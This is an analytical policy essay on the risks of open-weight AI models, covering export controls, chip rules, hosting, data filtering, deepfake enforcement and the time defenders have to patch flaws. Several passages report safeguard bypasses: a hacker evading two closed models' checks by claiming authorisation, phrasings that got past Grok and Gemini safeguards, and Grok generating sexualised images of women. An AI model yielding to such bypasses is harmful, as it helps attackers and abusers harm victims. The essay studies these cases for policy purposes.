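CAISI published these figures on July 8, after Commerce had lifted the order, and they cover the older Mythos Preview rather than Mythos 5. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of other models in AISI's tests from before the order, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On AISI's simulated corporate network, Mythos 5 nearly finished the 32-step attack, according to The Decoder, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

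Kimi K3 narrowed the gap but still trailed the best American models. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while they averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target's machine. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 did not rival Fable at hacking, although Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described it as a rival on key benchmarks.

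It is harder to show that the order covered the main risk. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, although it beat Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive. More importantly, the closed models were scored with their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. An attacker using Fable 5 would have had to get past the classifiers before reaching anything like Mythos's skill. By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of the requests in CAISI's test of ten exploit-writing tasks.

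Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that ordinary criminals don't need a frontier model. Uren describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and thinks the same person could now do it at home with Qwen 3.6. The two closed models' safeguards hardly slowed the hacker down. They flagged ten violations in total across more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got round these by claiming to have authorisation.

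Anthropic and OpenAI could at least have closed this hacker's accounts if they had noticed. Uren's conclusion that the debate is "moot" goes too far, because the best closed models were much better at the hardest attacks. But during the order's 18 days, its main benefit was protection against a broad bypass of Fable 5 that nobody had yet found. The order also left defenders without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and most of them for longer.

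### Did customers move to open models?

Customers who lost Fable 5 could fall back on Opus 4.8, so they did not need an open model to keep working. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports ratings of 1,587 for Fable 5, 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,266 for GLM-5.2 on a test of writing business documents. The usual formula for such ratings implies that judges would prefer Fable 5's document to GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time and Opus 4.8's to GLM-5.2's about 63%.

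American companies were already moving towards cheap Chinese models before June. Quartz (2026) reported in July that US companies on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since early February, with a weekly high of 46%. Fortune (2026) put the share at 58% by mid-July. The timing fits the critics' view that the order pushed customers away, but GLM-5.2 came out the same week, and open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, so their choices are weak evidence of what other businesses did.

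Ramp, which handles business spending, has broader data. Among its customers that spend on AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune (2026). The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 points in July to 43.5%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. This rules out a mass departure in the United States, though some businesses could have kept paying Anthropic while moving some of their work elsewhere. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, an August article, says the order was the main reason Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, and that growth has since recovered.

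The damage may have been greater abroad, where customers learned that Washington could cut them off without notice. Graylin and Rosenwasser think that loss of trust will be hard to repair. They cite a Japanese developer that advertised its model as free of export control risk, and a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published two days after the order. Both examples show that sellers and governments saw an opportunity, but neither shows how many customers left. Rio must also have begun its model before the order.

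## Which checks still bind once a capability can be copied?

The order that switched off Fable 5 would not have worked on a model that people had already downloaded. But there are many other places to intervene, from the factory that makes the chips to the website where a harmful image ends up. A check at any of these points binds if it changes what people do, given the other ways they could get the same capability.

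### A test for any check

The effect of a check depends on three numbers:

effect = s × p × (1 − d)

Here s is the share of all harmful use that passes through the check, p is the chance that the check stops it, and d, or displacement, is the share of those stopped who get the same capability another way. The result is the share of all harmful use that the check prevents.

For example, suppose people attempt 1,000 harmful uses of an AI tool each month, and 900 go through one company's service. The company stops 80% of those, or 720. In half of those cases the person finds another tool, and in the other half they give up, so the check prevents 360 harmful uses, or 36% of the total (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36). The table changes one number at a time, and all the numbers are invented.

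| | s | p | d | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% |
| The company stops every harmful use it sees | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Half as many people find another tool | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 54% |
| Nearly everyone finds another tool | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 3.6% |
| Most people run the tool at home | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8% |

Publishing a model's weights weakens a check in two ways. Fewer people use the service where the check operates, so s falls, and the people it stops can run the model elsewhere, so d rises.

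The combined effect of several checks can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose half the harmful users rely on one website and half on another, and everyone is willing to switch. Closing only one site would prevent no harm, but closing both would prevent all of it. A regulator that tested each closure separately would wrongly conclude that neither was worth doing.

The formula also treats all harmful uses alike. A teenager who gives up on making a fake nude of a classmate spares a real victim, so a 36% reduction is valuable there. But someone planning to attack a hospital will probably keep looking, and a check could stop a third of all attempts without stopping that one. The formula also leaves out the harmless users a check gets in the way of.

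### Chips and rented computing

Every model needs chips, and few companies can make advanced ones. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close that gap.

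Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres that already serve such customers at this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although shipments to American-owned companies there can be exempt.

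"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

The rule's threshold is far above the computing power anyone needs to misuse an existing model. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would fit on 18 H100s, leaving aside working memory, so a Chinese company could rent enough chips for about 40 copies without reaching the threshold. The rule doesn't affect customers from most other countries.

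Cutting off access to overseas data centres could still slow the release of new models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a delay like that would mean a longer wait for people everywhere who rely on them.

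This effect would be smaller if companies got their computing power in other ways. Meituan says it has already trained a large model on Chinese processors. A company could also stay under the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres, because the rule adds up computing power only across linked sites. Chips can also be smuggled. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At a rough price of $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, or about seven times the threshold.

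Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Gomes would build the check into the chips. Under one proposal, a tamper-resistant part of the chip would keep a signed record of the chip's activity, so that an inspector could verify, for example, that nobody had used it for a training run above some size. Gomes suggests starting with logs of large training runs, regular check-ins with a licensing authority, and a rule that the most capable models run only on registered hardware.

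Checks of this kind would help a government learn who is training large models, but they would do much less about modified ones. Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power, so rules based on the size of a training run tend to miss it. A log that covers only large runs would miss it too. Existing chips, including the gaming cards in people's homes, would also stay in use for years.

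### Deciding whether to publish

Before a model is published, the developer usually has the only copies, so a repair can reach nearly all of them. After publication, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, a repair reaches only the people who choose to install it. The developer therefore has to allow for its own mistakes before publishing.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b for dangerous abilities before publishing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on the practical know-how involved in dangerous biology. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models, some of them open, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

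These results could be a reason to hold the model back, since it was nearly as good as an expert, or to publish it, since people could already download equally good models. The second argument is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, and amounts to claiming that displacement would have been close to 1 if OpenAI had held the model back. But if ten developers in turn each publish a model two points better than the best one available, each can truthfully say that it added only two points, while the public ends up with a model 20 points better. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one.

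Governments have no clear procedure for stopping a release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have called restricting open releases one of the strongest possible safeguards, but have no mechanism for acting on it. The White House now has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain frontier models, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far.

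The same article describes what can happen when nobody insists on safeguards. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none, as in CAISI's test. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

Training GLM-5.2 to refuse would have helped less than this contrast suggests, because people who run a model themselves can remove its safeguards quickly and cheaply. It would still have stopped people without the skill or patience to do that. Z.ai can also enforce refusals on its own hosted service, where it alone controls the model. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of phrasings that reliably got past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both companies can repair these faults.

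A developer can also publish in stages, first offering a model as a hosted service and then releasing the weights after seeing how people misuse it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours intermediate options like this over a choice between fully open and fully closed. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights at most 11 days after the hosted service, which left little time to find and fix problems.

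### Leaving things out of the training data

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous skill in place. If the developer instead filters the relevant material out of the training data, the model may never learn the skill, and a user who wants to use it would have to teach it to the model.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, compared three generations of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Stability AI trained the first in 2022 on loosely filtered web images, which included a lot of sexual material. It filtered out sexual images for the second, later that year. Users complained, and the company appears to have let such images back in for the next version, SDXL, in 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted modified versions of each on Civitai, a site where people share them, and found 37,075 adult versions of the first generation, 186 of the second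 and 19,015 of SDXL.

Adult versions fell about 200-fold, from 37,075 in the first generation to 186 in the second, but this overstates what filtering did, because the second generation was unpopular for every purpose. Kamachee and colleagues report 49 adult versions for every 100 ordinary ones in the first generation and 20 in the second, which implies that ordinary versions also fell about 80-fold, from about 76,000 to about 930. So filtering seems to have cut the ratio of adult to ordinary versions by more than half, and the rest of the drop came from people abandoning the model, partly because it was filtered.

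Filtering also came too late to prevent much harm. People who wanted sexual images could keep using the unfiltered first generation, so displacement was probably close to 1. Filtering should do more when no unfiltered model of similar quality is available, so the first developers to publish a new capability have the most influence.

Those developers are few. Kamachee and colleagues found ten families of general-purpose open-weight video models with more than 10,000 monthly downloads. Five of the licences prohibited non-consensual intimate images, but that is hard to enforce against users the developer can't see. None of the technical reports mentioned testing whether users could retrain the model to make sexual content. Alibaba said it had filtered the data for its Wan models but gave no details, and Wan accounted for 40% of search results on adult Reddit forums, compared with 16% on ordinary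 ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how well safeguards for open-weight models will work.

### China's draft export controls

A rule that bound the few leading publishers would cover most of what people download, but only a government with power over them could impose it. For many of the best open-weight models, that government is China's. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

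On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of the aims is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

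The exemption for public technology reflects the fact that a government can't take back what people have already copied. The simplified licence could matter more, because a developer whose new open-weight model used a listed technology might need an official's permission to release it, however short the form. The effect would depend on what counts as a listed technology and how often the ministry refused.

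Even a complete halt to Chinese open-weight releases would have a limited effect, because users could switch to other open models. On Raschka's December figures, people who wanted open weights would have been about 84 days further behind the closed frontier without the Chinese models, a substantial delay but not a loss of access. Beijing may also use its power for other purposes. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic hacking or biological misuse.

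The US government has fewer controls available. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong with the same title as Gomes's paper, explains that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule controlled exports of some closed models' weights but exempted published weights. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and the November 2026 rule abolished the category for model weights.

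### Hosts

After a model is published, the next control point is the company that runs it for others. The largest models are too big for home computers, so most people who misuse one have to go through its developer or a third-party host. For Kimi K3, the share who do might be 90% or more. For Muse Glimmer, which fits on a gaming graphics card, it could be much lower.

The host of an open model can screen requests, keep records and close accounts, much as the provider of a closed model can. Screening tools are getting cheaper. Mistral, a French developer, released a small open-weight classifier called Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A host can run it on every request, although someone running the same open model at home can leave it out. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models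 can often deal with misuse better than export controls can.

Several hosts usually offer the same model, so if 19 out of 20 screen requests, a determined user can go to the twentieth. Voluntary screening will therefore stop mostly casual misuse, while a legal duty on every host in a large country to screen requests would leave only foreign hosts and private servers. Users can also avoid screening by renting bare chips and loading the model themselves, in which case the cloud company may not know which model it is.

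### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes show what these checks do after a capability has already spread. They are fake intimate images of real people, almost always women, made without their consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies 11 kinds of technology that support the abuse, including models, app stores, search engines and payment companies, and a check could operate at any of them.

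In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how far the capability had spread. They found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Each was a version of a general image model trained to depict a particular person. Making one took about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Of the roughly 2,000 deepfake models that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Some of the people depicted were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

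These counts don't measure abuse, because some of the models may only ever have produced innocent pictures, and one download could produce thousands of images or none. Hawkins and colleagues also left out models that people share privately. But uploading was concentrated. All the models counted came from 2,804 users, one of whom had uploaded 975, so a site willing to ban its most active uploaders could have removed many of the models.

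#### Payment companies and model libraries

Payment companies forced the first large change. In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. It then banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws in America and Europe. The ban would remove all of the roughly 35,000 models in the Oxford study, according to an update to the press release *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted sexual and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies and called the restrictions temporary, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

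Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed AI models of real people, and users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, whose policy forbids sexual content made without consent. Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

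That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues counted. Displacement was probably higher than 15%, because users are likely to have saved the most popular models first, and at least one other website archives Civitai's content to get round its rules. People who had already downloaded a model also kept it. But a newcomer in 2026 had to look harder than one in early 2025, and that may matter a lot for casual users.

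Payment pressure worked on Civitai because it is a business that needs customers' money, but it had no such power over volunteers who gave the models away. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, note that sites often replace lost card payments with cryptocurrency or fringe advertising, and that earlier research found that payment pressure had limited deterrent effects.

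#### App stores

App stores can remove "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, but many of these services don't need an app store. Kamachee and colleagues cite the research firm Graphika, which counted 24 million website visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. Graphika also found 52 Telegram groups, with at least a million users in total, that people used to get such images. Removing an app affects only part of the use, and people can easily switch to a website. Removal may still keep such tools away from some teenagers, who make up a substantial share of offenders.

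#### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but gave them a year to prepare. MrDeepfakes, the best-known deepfake site, shut down on May 5, a week after the House of Representatives passed the bill. Its operators said a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently.

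Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other websites, from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each site's deepfake section with a mix of other pornographic sections on the same site, weighted so that the mix closely tracked the deepfake section before the House vote. They used any later gap between the two to estimate the combined effect of the law and the closure.

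Activity rose after the law and the closure. On one site, the deepfake section had about 737 more posts a week than the comparison, and 111 more newly active contributors. On another, the section for AI-generated content gained about 103 posts a week. A request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, gained almost 3,300 posts a week. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% were requests for sexual deepfakes. The victims were often the posters' girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved the activity around without reducing it.

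Displacement from MrDeepfakes probably doesn't explain the whole increase. That site had collected 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 134 a week, and one of the other sites gained more than five times that. The comparison is rough, because posts on different sites aren't equivalent and MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end. Better AI tools are another likely cause. The method could not separate their effect from the law's, because a better image generator would raise activity in deepfake sections without affecting ordinary pornography. On the first site, activity had also begun to rise in March, before the House vote.

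The data end before May 2026, when platforms had to start complying with the removal rule. They are evidence about the announcement of a law and the closure of one site, but not about whether removing images on request works.

| Measure | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Payment pressure on Civitai | Civitai banned models of real people | Users kept their copies and moved more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face |
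| Payment pressure on Tensor.Art | It restricted sexual and celebrity models | The files people had already downloaded |
| Closure of MrDeepfakes | The best-known site and its forum disappeared | Activity rose on three other sites |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing the images became a federal crime, and victims can demand removal | Posting had not fallen by September 2025 |

#### Does it still help to act late?

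Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful once unprotected models are available, contrary to what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They cite evidence from online piracy. One study estimated that making pirated content harder to find, by removing links to it from search results, raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though anyone determined enough could still find a pirated film.

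The comparison supports a displacement rate below 1 for casual users, but it is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute. Having no substitute could make them give up or search harder.

Keeping a model closed protects people only if its owner uses that control to stop misuse. In late December 2025, people began using xAI's Grok to produce sexualised images of women on the social network X. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 7,751 such images in one hour in January. xAI controlled every request, so it could have stopped Grok from producing almost all of them. X partly restricted the feature, but only after a public backlash.

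### The person and the target

A law against harmful use applies whichever model the offender used, so switching models does not avoid it. Within one country, s is close to 1 and displacement is low. The main limit is p, because police find only some offenders. In 2025, police made dozens of arrests connected to an online community that shared AI-generated child abuse images and had hundreds of members. That is a larger share than one might expect, but police had to find the community first.

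Punishing a few people can also deter others who think they could be punished too. This may work better for deepfakes than for anonymous hacking, since victims can often name an offender who targets a classmate or colleague.

Some laws apply to developers. Arkansas passed one in April 2025 that lets the state's attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator that people used to make deepfakes, if it lacked reasonable safeguards. The threat of a lawsuit matters to a company with assets in Arkansas, but it will hardly deter an anonymous volunteer or a foreign developer that does no business there. Ding and colleagues also note that several state laws criminalize creating such images but don't clearly define who counts as the creator, when a developer, an app and a user may all have had a part.

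The last control point is the system that somebody attacks or uses. A hospital that repairs a flaw in its software stops every attack that depends on that flaw, whether the attacker got help from Mythos 5, GLM-5.2 or nobody. A website can likewise check its visitors, and a social network can remove an intimate image, without knowing which model anyone used. Publishing weights therefore doesn't weaken these checks directly, although better models give attackers more to try. The checks can also cause displacement, where attackers move to another victim. If half of all hospitals repair a flaw, some attackers will turn to the other half, so the country as a whole gains less than each hospital that made the repair.

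### The dispute over open weights

In the summer of 2026, some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. The industry replied on July 24 with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

The letter argues that if many firms can run and adapt the same strong model, they compete on price, and small companies can build on it without training their own. It also argues that a customer with its own copy keeps control of its data and can't lose the model because a supplier changes its mind. It adds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter acknowledges that modified models are "difficult to trace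 or reverse", but it opposes prohibition.

Many signatories would benefit directly from these policies. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Fireworks and Together AI charge for hosting them. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, and the price competition is real. The security argument is harder to judge. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

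Anthropic used to complain mainly that rivals were copying its models, but The Next Web reports that it now names safety as its main worry about open weights. The case for that worry is strong where a single successful misuse could be catastrophic, since nobody can withdraw a published model after discovering what it can do. It is weaker for ordinary misuse, where equivalent models are already available. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in opposing open models, because it sells closed models that compete with them.

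There is also an argument from freedom, both for adults who make consensual sexual images and for governments. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a model needs much the same ability to make these images as to make abusive ones, so a filter that blocks one also blocks the other. Some jurisdictions would probably protect the consensual kind as free speech. For governments, the issue is independence. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a study that found only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with AI chips. Countries without them can either run a small open-weight model on ordinary servers or send their citizens' data to a foreign company.

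Gomes goes further, arguing that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative may displace risk instead of reducing it. People would turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where regulators can see less. Gomes cites the smuggling case and a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools.

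That evidence shows some displacement happens, but not how much. The 69% is a share of organisations, and a company counts if one employee breaks the rule. The smuggling concerns chips, not weights. For a restriction to increase total harm, displaced use would have to be both common and worse than what it replaced. If half the people it stopped went elsewhere, each would have to do more than twice as much harm as before. That is possible if they move from a host that reports crimes to one that ignores them, but Gomes doesn't measure this. If 95% went elsewhere, each would have to do just over 5% more harm. So Gomes's warning is most persuasive for models with close substitutes, and least persuasive for a model well ahead of everything people can download.

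Of these checks, a national restriction leaves users with the closest substitutes. In Just Security, opponents of shutting down American open-weight development argue that a shutdown would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The recent figures support this, since the best open-weight model is already Chinese and a ban on American ones would remove only weaker alternatives. By contrast, hosts and large companies would probably obey a ban on using Chinese models in the United States, so it would change what businesses use, but people with their own copies could carry on using them.

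Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects a ban but says the industry's campaign "overshot its mark". It proposes requiring developers of open models, like developers of closed ones, to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. This rule could bind a developer under American law before anyone else has a copy, when a check is strongest. It would not affect a foreign release unless that developer's government had a similar rule or American hosts had to refuse models that failed the test. A requirement on hosts would reach most American users of very large models but few users of small ones.

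## Do the months before a capability spreads give enough time to prepare?

Most checks on a frontier model slow the spread of its capabilities without stopping it. Falling costs let more developers reproduce a capability each year, and only one of them has to publish it for it to spread. These checks are therefore useful mainly for the delay they create, which helps only if defenders use it to prepare.

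### The idea of a preparation window

Heim and Pilz, summarising a model of falling costs they developed with Brown, describe a short "critical period" between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to smaller groups. Because leading developers will usually see a capability first, Heim and Pilz want them to warn governments. They want governments to build defences before the period ends and, in some cases, to gain time by limiting irresponsible groups' access to computing power.

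*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on the defences. It argues that controlling which systems people build and how those systems spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It recommends adaptation, meaning reducing the harm expected from a given level of spread.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't do it yet. She argues that a government can realistically restrict the most advanced training runs, since these need enormous data centres. It can't indefinitely restrict a fixed ability, such as helping a novice break into a power grid, because that ability gets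 cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new capabilities private for a while, as closed developers mostly do now, and better forecasts can let defenders start sooner. Toner doesn't claim these measures will be enough. Somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, or AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once.

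In July 2026, the UK's AISI measured the lag between closed and open models in hacking ability at four to seven months. It describes this lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

### The arithmetic

For defenders of software, a simple sum shows whether the window is long enough:

slack = lag − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)

Suppose open models reach some hacking skill 6 months after defenders first get a model that has it. Defenders take 1 month to find the flaws that the new skill exposes, software makers take 1 month to write the fixes, and users take 5 months to install them. The slack is 6 − (1 + 1 + 5) = −1 month, so attackers have a month to exploit flaws that many users have not repaired. Halving the installation time would recover two and a half months, compared with only two weeks from halving the time to find flaws.

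Some of the measured times are better than this. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on giving a strong hacking model to defenders, covers the first two steps. Within a month, most of the participating organisations had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and a serious flaw took an average of two weeks to patch. For installation, Verizon's 2024 data breach report estimated that organisations needed about 55 days after a patch was released to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8% of those flaws were still open after a year.

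| Case | Lag | Find | Fix | Install | Slack, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Half of systems repaired | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Half of systems repaired, shorter lag | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Half of systems repaired, fix takes 90 days | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Slowest 8% of systems | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 12 or more | −7.5 or worse |

The 90 days in the fourth row come from the software industry's usual practice of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. The two-week average is probably too low because it leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Verizon's figure is probably also too low for most flaws, because organisations hurry to fix the ones that attackers are already using.

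The table shows that the average matters less than the slowest users. Hospitals, factories and utilities tend to be among them, because they can't easily switch equipment off and may have to wait for its manufacturer to approve an update. The WannaCry ransomware spread through a flaw in Windows 59 days after Microsoft published a fix in March 2017, and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. Some old equipment no longer gets updates, so a longer lag wouldn't help its owners patch it.

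Defenders may also have to install patches faster just to stay as safe as they are now, since Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found for Epoch AI that open models shorten the time between a published fix and attacks on the flaw it repairs. Some defences, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or keeping logs that reveal an intruder, work even when a patch arrives late, which is partly why Anthropic recommends them.

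### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to create a preparation window. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. By May 22, these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

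Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The scan led to a backlog of work.

| Stage reached by May 22 | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported the flaw and rated it serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked the report | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
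| The flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

The stages don't line up exactly, because the 530 include reports that some maintainers asked for before anyone had checked them. But the table leaves little doubt that people were the bottleneck. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool based on the weaker Opus 4.7.

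The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted flaws of every severity and found that maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 that Anthropic had disclosed, or 6%. Among serious flaws, the share was 14%. Both counts date from less than seven weeks after the announcement, and many more patches were probably on the way. Anthropic also thinks it missed some patches that maintainers made without public notice.

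In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected outsiders to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but this leaves outsiders unable to check most of its results. Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. In CAISI's later tests, it was well ahead at turning known flaws into working attacks, but that is a different skill from finding them. Mozilla's result supports Anthropic's claim about finding flaws, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

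Few organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more would join, so they had eight weeks less to prepare than the first 50. A small hospital or a town's water company had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in the software it used.

### How long the head start lasted

The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 129 days after Mythos Preview. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that only trusted partners could use it at first. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds. The weights were public by around mid-September,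 about a month after the announcement. The first Glasswing partners therefore had roughly five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and those who joined in June had about three and a half.

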